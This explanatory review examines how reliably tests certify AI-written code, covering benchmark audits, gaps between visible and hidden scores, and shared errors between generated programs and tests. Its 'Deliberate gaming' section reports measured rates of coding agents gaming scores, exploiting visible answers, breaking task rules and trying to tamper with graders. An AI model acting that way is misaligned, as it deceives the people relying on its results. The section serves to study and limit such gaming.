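| Problems where more than 5% of wrong submissions pass | 81 | 27 |
| Problems where more than 20% of wrong submissions pass | 43 | 8 |
| Correct submissions that pass, average over problems | 99.99% | 89.98% |

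The share of wrong programs that pass varies widely from problem to problem. On the median problem, the original tests rejected more than 99% of the wrong submissions, but on 43 problems they let through more than a fifth. The average f for a benchmark is therefore not enough to tell how far to trust a passing program on a particular problem.

The new tests rejected about 10% of the submissions labelled correct, and some of those submissions were wrong. On one problem, the generated inputs exposed bugs in about 7% of the programs labelled correct. On another, the inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time, and the share that passed fell from 100% to 12%. Other generated inputs broke the rules of the problem, so failing on them didn't show that a program was wrong.

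Both changes affect how likely a passing program is to be correct. Suppose a model writes one correct program in a hundred for a problem with the average rates. A program that passes the original tests then has about an 11% chance of being correct. The added tests raise that chance to about 30%, even after allowing for the correct programs they reject, but most passing programs are still wrong. These figures assume that a model's mistakes are as easy to catch as those of human contestants, which the experiment didn't test.

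Chambon and colleagues then discarded the worst of the generated tests and dropped any problem on which more than 5% of the wrong submissions still passed or more than 25% of the correct ones failed. Researchers assembling training data can drop problems because they have thousands of others, but a company that needs one particular program has to find better tests for it.

### Repairing code that is nearly right

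*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which measures how well models repair programs, found much lower error rates. Its developers had language models insert bugs into correct programs, then asked nine models to fix them. Experienced programmers examined 100 of the patches that passed the tests and found no errors. The developers also submitted 216 passing patches to LeetCode, a programming-practice site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%.

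These samples are small. With no errors in 100 patches, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, and with four in 216, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. For comparison, the paper cites a false-positive rate of 6.5%, from a sample of 101, on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems for which models write programs from scratch.

The developers suggest that the rate is low because repair starts from a program that is already nearly correct. If a model changes only a line or two, there are few new mistakes for the tests to catch. The four rejected patches fit this explanation, since they contained more unnecessary changes on average than the accepted ones. However, four cases are too few to confirm it.

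GenProg also started from nearly correct programs, large ones that usually failed a single test, but most of its passing patches were wrong. A nearly correct starting point therefore can't be the whole explanation. One difference is the quality of the tests. The debugging benchmark keeps an inserted bug only if the existing tests detect it, and it takes its programs from sources with unusually thorough tests. GenProg relied on the tests that a project's developers had written, some of which barely checked the output.

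The models were also much better at proposing repairs. Between 58% and 79% of their patches passed the tests, depending on the model. If 75% of a model's patches are correct and the tests accept 5% of the wrong ones, about 1.6% of the passing patches are wrong, which is close to the measured rate. With the same tests but a generator that is right once in a thousand attempts, 98% of the passing patches would be wrong. The low rate of wrong patches on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that its tests could safely filter a million random patches.

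### Correct programs that fail

Recent audits of larger programming benchmarks have more often found the opposite error, in which correct programs fail the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 bug-fixing tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed.

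In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type information when drawing diagrams. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name failed.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task came from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three problems. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed on the other two.

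More sampling can eventually get past such tests, but it can take many attempts. If half of a model's patches are correct, but only one correct patch in a thousand happens to use the required name, the first pass takes about 2,000 samples on average. A model that has memorized the original fix from its training data can pass much sooner. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required an unmentioned parameter in the web framework Django, and the model's reasoning referred to the Django version that introduced it.

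OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Most of the problems it lists would cause tests to reject good work, but some tests were too weak and accepted incomplete solutions. Human reviewers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's AI-assisted review.

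The company Datacurve measured both kinds of error on the same benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company took 30 random tasks, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. For DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in that comparison, and the judge may also have made mistakes.

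At the SWE-Bench Pro error rates, the wrong patches that pass partly offset the correct ones that fail in a model's score. If half of a model's patches were correct, 42% would pass, which is not far from the true 50%. But about one in ten of the passing patches would be wrong, and a quarter of the correct patches would have been rejected. Even a correct patch may not be good enough for a project's maintainers, as the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) indicates.

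In the worst case, a test passes only if the program gives the wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers had written an "is not one of" operator that did the same thing as "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark had copied the old tests. One of them applies the operator to 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3, and passes only if the result is "false". The filter therefore rejects every correct program, however many candidates are generated.

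## Do programs built against visible tests work on unseen cases?

When a language model writes hundreds of programs without running the tests, as in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, a wrong program passes only by luck. An agent that can run the tests can revise its program to fit them, so passing is much weaker evidence that the program works on unseen cases.

Suppose a program must handle 100 kinds of input, and an agent can run tests for 20 of them. The first draft handles 60 kinds, spread evenly, so it passes 12 of the 20 tests. That 60% is a fair estimate of how the draft would do in use. The agent then repairs the eight failures, and the program passes all 20 tests. If each repair helps only the kind of input in the test, the program still handles only 60% of the 80 untested kinds. If each repair removes a fault that also affected three untested kinds, the program handles 90% of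 them.

A program can pass the tests it was built against and still fail on other cases, just as a machine learning model can score well on its training data by memorising it. Researchers therefore measure models on held-out data, which isn't used in training. Visible tests, which an agent can run while it works, are like training data, and hidden tests, which it can't run or read, are like held-out data. A large drop from the visible score to the hidden one suggests that the program fits the visible tests too closely, although the hidden tests may simply be harder.

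### Revising a patch until it passes

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared patches that passed a test on the first try with patches that a model had revised until they passed. For each of 449 bug-fixing tasks, one tool proposed a patch and another wrote a test from the bug report. Both tools ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The first patch passed its test for 229 bugs, and 50 of those patches (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For the other 220 bugs, the model revised the patch, or occasionally the test, up to 15 times. This produced 22 more passes, but 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden tests. The higher failure rate is probably partly because these bugs were harder. The revisions produced a net gain of only five correctly fixed bugs, because one of the eight successes had been correct before the model revised it and revision broke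 two other correct patches.

The researchers also let the model revise its patches against the benchmark's own tests. Of the 223 patches that then passed, 13 broke something that had worked before. These rates are out of date because current agents are far better at fixing bugs than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but newer models show the same pattern on harder work.

### OWE-Bench

The most detailed comparison of visible and hidden scores comes from OWE-Bench, which the company Mercor published in November 2026. Of its 26 tasks, eight are in software engineering, seven in scientific computing, six in machine learning and five in physical engineering. The agent gets a starting solution and some cases to work with, and a separate grader then scores its finished submission on hidden cases.

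For 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues could also score the same submissions on the provided cases, using the same formula. The average was about 43% on the provided cases and 26% on the hidden ones, a gap of 18 points. All 14 models scored lower on the hidden cases, 13 of them by 10 to 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 35. Gemini 4 Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if only the provided cases had counted.

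Part of the gap is by design. One task is to detect faults in machines from their vibrations, and the hidden cases come from machines unlike those in the provided data. Another is to fill in cloud-covered parts of satellite images, and the hidden cases come from new regions. Without these two tasks, the average gap falls to 12 points. On the concrete-building task, the researchers also scored the best known designs on both sets to check whether the hidden cases were just harder. The agents' gap was about 11 points wider than the gap for those designs, and building size accounted for about half of the difference.

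Mercor also chose unusually difficult tasks. About 400 proposed tasks passed the automated checks, and 26 made it into the benchmark. Reviewers rejected a task if a leading agent averaged two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the estimated ceiling. Removing tasks with high hidden scores probably also leaves a larger share of tasks whose provided cases are misleading, so the gap may well be smaller on ordinary engineering work.

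### Choosing the best of eight attempts

A system that generates many programs and keeps the best one doesn't need accurate scores, as long as the scores rank the programs correctly. If every program scored exactly 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the visible ones, the program with the best visible score would still be the best.

On OWE-Bench, visible scores partly predicted which attempts would do best on the hidden cases. A random attempt scored 25.8% on the hidden cases, and the attempt with the best visible score out of eight scored 32.2%, a gain of 6.4 points. Perfect selection would have gained 12.2 points, so selecting by visible score achieved about half of the possible gain. The share was 71% in physical engineering and machine learning, but only about a third in software engineering.

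The results for individual tasks show why:

| Task | Average score on provided cases | Average score on hidden cases | Share of the possible gain that visible scores captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model to solve chess puzzles | 25.6% | 25.5% | 99% |
| Design concrete buildings | 27.9% | 24.8% | 74% |
| Design an electric aircraft | 42.3% | 29.1% | 83% |
| Speed up MicroPython, a small version of Python | 46.9% | 21.8% | 19% |
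| Compress a record of database changes into a short script | 73.7% | 19.4% | 7% |
| Detect faults in unfamiliar machines | 100% | 33.1% | 0% |

The aircraft designs scored 13 points lower on the hidden flights than on the visible ones, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. On the fault-detection task, every submission had a perfect visible score, so the visible scores could not be used to choose between them. In general, the more the visible scores overstated the hidden ones, the less useful they were for choosing between submissions.

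In software tasks, one wrong answer can reduce a program's score to zero, however fast it runs. Of the 896 software attempts, 134 (about one in seven) passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

Many of these failures came from ordinary engineering mistakes. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up individual practice programs for MicroPython instead of the interpreter that runs them all. Claude Opus 5.5 tested its database scripts mainly on patterns that its own rules already handled. On another database task, the first batch was unusually large, at a million rows, and Claude never tested it at full size. Cole and colleagues analysed one model's failed attempts on each of the seven tasks where visible scores were the worst guide to choosing among attempts. In five of the seven, the main failure was that the agent hadn't tested its work on anything like the hidden cases.

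### What the agents expected

After each attempt, the researchers gave the same model a log of its work and asked it to predict its hidden score. All 14 models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. Their 80% prediction ranges contained the true score only 55% of the time. The models predicted a drop of 5.5 points on the hidden cases, but the actual drop was 18. In half of the attempts, the agent named a risk that its work wouldn't carry over to new cases, yet the predictions for those attempts were just as far off.

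Telling agents to check their changes more carefully made little difference to hidden scores. Cole and colleagues took 192 finished submissions for two tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's functions in memory, and gave a new agent one more hour on each. They did this twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to compare every change with the existing version and keep the original if nothing was better. Agents given the second instruction resubmitted the original unchanged in 18% of cases, compared with 3% under the neutral instruction, but the average hidden scores differed by only 0.1 points. Across both sets, 92 submissions got worse during the extra hour, and in 80 of them the visible score stayed level or rose, so an agent relying on it would have had no warning.

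Checks developed on the visible cases can still help with unseen ones. In two tasks, agents wrote programs to reconstruct machine parts from drawings or 3D scans. GPT-6.1 Sol's programs compared each reconstruction with the original drawing or scan and used the result to correct it. When the researchers disabled this comparison, the score fell by 47 points on the visible parts, which the agent had practised on, and by 26 points on the hidden ones.

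### One long attempt or two short ones

Anyone with a fixed budget has to choose between more attempts and longer ones. Cole and colleagues tested this choice on five tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They compared one full-length run with the better of two half-length runs, judged by visible score. They repeated the comparison 48 times for each model on each task, for a total of 1,440 runs.

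The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average than the run chosen from two half-length ones. A half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full-length one, and choosing the better of two recovered 4.0 of those points. Perfect selection would still have left the pair 3.4 points behind. The long run led by 13 points at training a language model to handle longer texts, but the two methods roughly tied on arranging functions in memory and filling in satellite images.

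Opus 5.5 never ran out of time in this experiment. It read its deadline at the start and planned its work to fit, so it stopped sooner when the limit was shorter. On the aircraft task, it scored 14 points higher when told it had eight hours instead of four, although most of its eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The results therefore depend partly on how a model plans its time. Cole and colleagues didn't test larger numbers of shorter runs, so a search with hundreds of brief attempts might compare differently.

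### Agents that build agents

Wang, Qian and colleagues found a much wider gap in *AgentSWE* (October 2026), where they asked coding agents to build other agents, each for one recurring job such as translating scientific PDFs. Ten of the 25 tasks ask for a new agent, ten ask for new features in an existing one, and five ask for a higher score on an established benchmark.

In the tasks that ask for new agents or features, the builder has a written list of requirements but only two visible cases. The researchers grade the result on six hidden cases, which also cover requirements that the visible ones leave out. The benchmark tasks have more cases of both kinds, bringing the totals to 150 visible and 365 hidden.

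In the main experiment, five models each attempted all 25 tasks. Eleven of the 50 new agents had scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases by the end of development. Those eleven averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, slightly below the average of 11.2 for all 50, so a high visible score did not indicate a good agent.

With only two visible cases, some gap between visible and hidden results is unsurprising. Of the 270 attempts at hidden cases that Wang and colleagues traced, 157 failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the new agent crashed or ran out of time. A language model graded the new agents and features, so some grades may be wrong.

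The benchmark tasks give a cleaner comparison, because the visible and hidden cases come from the same pool and are scored by the benchmark's own rules. The builders raised their visible scores by 13.1 points on average, but their hidden scores by only 1.8. On PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 59.4 points on the visible cases but lost 15.1 on the hidden ones. It had written separate instructions for each category of task in the visible cases, and these did more harm than good on the hidden ones.

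Two visible cases raised scores on hidden cases, but four raised them no further. For a PDF translator, the average hidden score rose from 0 with no visible cases to 34.3 with two, and was 33.2 with four. For a tool that turns documents into editable slides, it rose from 4.2 to 33.5, then fell to 15.2. Each average comes from only three builds, so the fall may be due to chance.

Repeated builds with the same model and settings also varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts to extend a tutoring program. This variation makes bulk generation attractive if the good build can be identified, but visible cases may not be enough to identify it. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's database-analysis agents scored 99 on the visible cases but 11.0 and 6.5 on the hidden ones.

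### Larger programs leave more untested

A large program can pass a test for every feature and still fail when someone uses two features together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for JSON, a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel at about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both in the same query.

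Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. On tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine in ten runs stayed below, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

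The number of feature combinations may explain the trend. Going from 10 features to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, a 110-fold increase, while a visible suite with one test per feature grows only tenfold. Giving the agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

Small changes to large programs can fail in the same way. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 119 repair tasks from scientific software in 20 fields, averaging about 80,000 lines of code per task. The hidden tests change details such as the size of the data or the order of the inputs. Eight agents scored between 93% and 100% on the visible tests and between 52% and 76% on the hidden ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed every visible test, but 69 of its 119 repairs failed at least one hidden test.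 The best agent, Claude Opus 5, passed all the hidden tests on 47.9% of the tasks.

### When visible scores hold up

Visible and hidden scores are sometimes close. On five of the nine OWE-Bench tasks where both sets of cases came from the same source, the gap was at most 3.1 points. The chess task is one of them. A language model that has learned to solve one set of puzzles will do about as well on another set of the same kind.

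Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, found no drop in scores from public to hidden cases on 41 kinds of electrical-engineering problem, such as calculating the current in a short circuit. The hidden cases were public ones with new numbers. The agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, averaged 0.973 out of 1 on the public cases and 0.995 on the hidden ones. The other two agents also did slightly better on the hidden cases.

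However, this is weak evidence about programs built against visible tests. The agents solved each case separately, so they had no program to fit to the public cases. Each kind of case also had only one public and one hidden example, and the scores were too close to the maximum to show much difference.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) gives a stronger example. In the study, agents improved a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. In each run, an agent could try up to 40 versions and score them on 100,000 flights from 2006. The researchers then scored the final version on a hidden set of a million other flights from the same year. Over 312 runs, the runs of each agent and model ranked almost the same by visible score as by hidden score, with a correlation of 0.99. Choosing the best of three attempts by visible score worked as well as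 choosing by hidden score.

The large number of visible cases probably explains much of this. An agent with forty tries has little chance of fitting the quirks of 100,000 flights, whereas a program can easily fit two examples. The hidden flights also came from the same year as the visible ones, which mattered too.

When the researchers tried the programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement remained. Across this experiment and a follow-up, 446 programs followed the task's rules. All of them did at least as well as the starting program on the 2006 flights, but 33 did worse than it on the 2007 flights. Choosing the best of three attempts still helped on the 2007 flights, but only about a quarter as much as it had on the 2006 ones.

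### Deliberate gaming

Sometimes an agent pursues a higher score without doing the work that the score is supposed to measure. But most gaps between visible and hidden scores can arise without this, because an agent can try to meet the whole specification and still miss cases that it didn't test. Zhao and colleagues call any gap between the two scores "reward hacking", whatever its cause.

Cole and colleagues counted deliberate gaming separately. Language models reviewed all 2,912 OWE-Bench attempts, and people checked each case that went into the count. The count came to 38 attempts, or 1.3%, with rates for individual models between zero and 5.3%. Gaming this rare can't explain much of an 18-point average gap. The review may have missed some cases, though, so a model with no recorded cases could still have gamed a task.

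Other studies have found very different rates of gaming. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR, which found gaming in 7 of 164 attempts by OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks. They also cite a machine-learning benchmark on which the rate reached 47.9% for one family of agents. The rate also depends on what users ask for. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), simulated users repeatedly pressed agents to raise a visible score. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, 403 runs exploited the visible answers. Agents did this sooner under more pressure, and explicitly telling them not to mostly stopped it.

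OWE-Bench limits gaming by grading submissions in a separate environment, with hidden cases and a clean copy of the checking code. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Eight other attempts at gaming earned some credit, but the researchers set those scores to zero, which changed no model's average by more than 0.13 points. Separate grading prevents an agent from changing the result directly, and hidden cases greatly lower the score of a solution that works only on the visible ones.

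Rare gaming matters more when programs are generated in bulk. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, though Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka make no claim about intent. If each attempt has that 3.2% chance, ten attempts have a 28% chance of including at least one violation, and a hundred have a 96% chance. The seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the rules, so a system that keeps the highest-scoring run from a large batch is likely to choose one that broke them, unless it checks for violations first.

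## What if the same system writes the program and the tests?

In most of the experiments so far, people supplied the tests, but most programming tasks come with only a description. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *CodeT* (2022) that nobody can expect users of a coding assistant to write tests for every problem. The obvious solution is to have the language model write the tests too. It can write them as easily as it writes programs, but every test then depends on the model's understanding of the task.

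### Choosing programs by agreement

CodeT uses one model for both jobs, and it starts from a description with no example inputs or outputs:

1. The model writes 100 programs for the task.
2. The model gets the same description again, followed by an empty function and the word "assert", which begins a test in Python. It continues the text with an input and an expected output. Repeating this produces up to 500 tests.
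3. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, and submits a program from the group with the highest score.

One task was to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests and scored 13,298 (61 × 218). Another 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold. They passed 226 tests, at least eight of which must have been wrong, but scored only 6,780. CodeT chose the correct group because its score counts programs as well as tests.

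With the strongest model in the study, randomly chosen programs solved 47.0% of the HumanEval problems, and the programs CodeT chose solved 65.8%. At least one of the 100 programs was correct on 92.1% of these problems, so CodeT achieved about two-fifths of the possible gain. CodeT also raised the share of problems solved from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP, but only from 1.8% to 2.2% on the hardest problems in a third benchmark, APPS.

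Researchers still use the method. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) compares its technique with CodeT, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard generated tests that appear invalid.

CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples and that wrong programs rarely agree with each other. Under those conditions, agreement between a program and a test is very strong evidence that both are right. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time, independently, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over 100 possibilities. Both are right in 64% of cases, and they agree on the same wrong answer in 0.04%, so a program that passes the test is right 99.9% of the time.

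### When program and test share a misreading

Agreement is weaker evidence when there is only one likely mistake. Suppose a shop's specification says that delivery is free on orders over $50, and the only plausible misreading is that an order of exactly $50 also qualifies. A model makes a mistake of this kind 20% of the time, and its test checks the order of exactly $50. If the program and the test misread independently, 100 such tasks turn out as follows on average:

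- In 64, both are right and the program passes.
- In 4, both are wrong and the program passes.
- In 32, one is right and the other wrong, so the program fails.

Of the 68 programs that pass, 64 are right, or about 94%. If misreadings always occur in the program and its test together, all 100 programs pass and 80 are right, the same share as with no test.

Real cases can lie anywhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two judges with error rates p₁ and p₂, whose errors have correlation ρ:

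chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When both error rates are 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Correlation between misreadings | Programs that pass, out of 100 | Passing programs that are wrong | Share of passing programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 4 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 76 | 8 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 84 | 12 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 92 | 16 | 83% |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 80% |

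The pass rate rises as the tests become less useful. If a model's programs nearly always pass its own tests, the model may be very accurate, or it may be making the same mistakes in its programs and its tests, and the pass rate doesn't show which.

More samples help if the model's errors are independent, but not if it repeats the same error. If each sample had its own 20% chance of misreading the specification, a majority vote of 11 samples would be right 98.8% of the time. But suppose the model misreads one specification in five, the same way every time. Given a misread specification, a thousand programs would all ship a $50 order free, and a thousand tests would all accept that result. Generating more programs would leave the share of correct ones at 80%.

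CodeT ran into this problem. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, one of the weaker models wrote a correct program but CodeT ranked a different group of programs first. Chen and colleagues attributed about a fifth of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

In one ambiguous task, the program had to sort a list up or down depending on "sum( first index value, last index value)". Three programs correctly added the first and last numbers, and passed 158 tests. Four programs added up the whole list, and passed 138. Each group's score was its number of programs multiplied by the number of tests they passed, so the wrong group won, 552 points to 474, because it had one more program.

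### Wrong tests reject correct programs

If the misreadings are independent, 16 of the 32 programs that fail in the delivery example are correct and fail because the test is wrong. A longer test suite makes such rejections more likely, because one wrong test is enough to reject a correct program.

CodeT partly avoids this problem because it doesn't require a program to pass every test. Wrong tests can still do harm if wrong programs pass them, because the tests then raise the score of that group of programs. Chen and colleagues call such tests "toxic".

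In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) had three systems write tests for the functions in HumanEval. Running the tests produced 151 errors, 64% of which were failed assertions, where the function's output didn't match what the test expected. HumanEval's functions are supposed to be correct, so most of these failures probably came from wrong tests. Amazon Q produced nearly half of the errors and GPT-4o about a sixth, so the risk of faulty tests depends heavily on the model.

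When a test fails, an agent has to decide whether to change the program or the test. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes the tests first and then the program, and it may revise both after a failure. This can keep a correct program from being rejected because of a wrong test, but the model can also change a correct test so that a wrong program passes.

Suppose the agent in the delivery example settled its 32 disagreements by tossing a coin. On average, it would choose the right reading in 16 of them. All 100 programs would then pass and 80 would be right, again no better than with no tests. The tests help only if the agent is better than chance at deciding whether the program or the test is wrong.

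### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced a similar problem with human programmers long before language models. In N-version programming, several versions of a program are written separately and the majority output is used. Some engineers also proposed testing critical software by writing two versions and accepting any output that both versions produced, which would avoid having to calculate the right answers. A generated test is a similar check, because its expected output comes from a second attempt to work out what the program should do.

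Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to check radar points against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

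The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

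About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result in borderline cases when the comparison has limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical methods and geometry, not the specification.

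### The dispute

The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. They argued that the results reflected a "casual programming process", too little testing and a problem too small to allow much variety. In their own study, six versions written under stricter rules had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

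Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that what matters is whether programs fail on the same inputs, which the UCLA study hadn't tested. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. They also noted that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left little room for variety. A NASA group that included one of the critics later tested 20 versions from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

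Stricter testing may not remove the shared faults either. In the UCLA study, one pair of identical faults was among the 82 found before acceptance, and another was among only 11 found afterwards. These numbers are small, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that people who write tests are likely to make the same errors as people who write programs. If so, the faults that testing misses will tend to be the shared ones.

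Knight and Leveson concluded that, for their program, calculations that assume versions fail independently would overstate the reliability of N-version programming. They did not conclude that the technique is useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that the case for simply assuming independence in life-critical software is too weak.

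### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 models in five agent tools and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

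Most of the overlap came from one mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them. A test writer who made the same mistake would calculate the same wrong answer.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. It mainly removed failures peculiar to one program. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group of three failed on more than 419. Voting did not remove the circle mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

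### Hiding the code from the test writer

A coding agent often writes its tests after the program, in the same conversation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how this affects the tests. They had five models write programs for three sets of Python tasks and, for each task, kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests. Each model then wrote tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty program or in a new one with only the task description. A fault counted as found if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

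Tests written after the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, and tests written separately found 25%. All five models did better with separate tests.

The number of tests and the amount of code they ran don't explain the difference. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, averaged more than 95% for every model in both cases. In many cases, tests written from the description alone exposed the faulty behaviour less frequently, but they were more likely to expect the right output when they did. This suggests that a model which has seen the code tends to write down what the code does as the correct answer.

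Even in a new conversation, seeing the code can make a model worse at finding faults. When the researchers showed a model both the description and the faulty program in a new session, the share of faults it found was about 13 percentage points lower than with the description alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or for a second look at the tests, didn't close the gap. With the second look, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests as it had from the description alone, but still found fewer faults. Telling agents to check their changes more carefully also made little difference to their hidden scores on OWE-Bench.

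Hiding the code removes one source of shared error, but the model can still misread the description the same way twice. The separate tests missed three-quarters of the faults. Suppose 80% of a model's programs are correct, and its tests miss faults at these rates but never reject a correct program. About 82% of the passing programs would be correct with tests written after the code, and 84% with separate tests. The study used faults chosen to be hard to find, so both kinds of test would probably catch a larger share of ordinary ones.

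Writing the tests first guarantees that the test writer hasn't seen the code, but the program and the tests may still not be independent, because the model may read the tests while it writes the program. If a test requires a $50 order to ship free, an agent that has to pass it will write a program that ships the order free. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, since their separate tests and faulty programs came from conversations that shared only the task description.

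### Using a different model

A second model might misread different specifications than the first does. CodeT's experiments offer some support for this. CodeGen, an early open model, solved 36.7% of the HumanEval problems when CodeT used tests written by CodeGen itself, and 47.7% when it used tests from the strongest Codex model. But the Codex model also wrote more accurate tests, so the gain may have come from the tests' accuracy rather than their independence.

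Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured independence more directly. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, and the researchers took majority votes among programs that had passed three basic tests. Voting among three programs from the same model gave 27% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and voting among three from a mixture of models gave 44%. Using five programs didn't raise either figure.

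Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made little difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are the most important cases to test. Even the best pair of models did slightly worse than the stronger of the two alone.

The researchers read roughly 650 of the faulty programs and found less variety in the faults than in the test results. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. These programs determined how the values on a grid were connected from totals such as the grid's size, without looking at where the values were.

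Studies outside programming have also found that different models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

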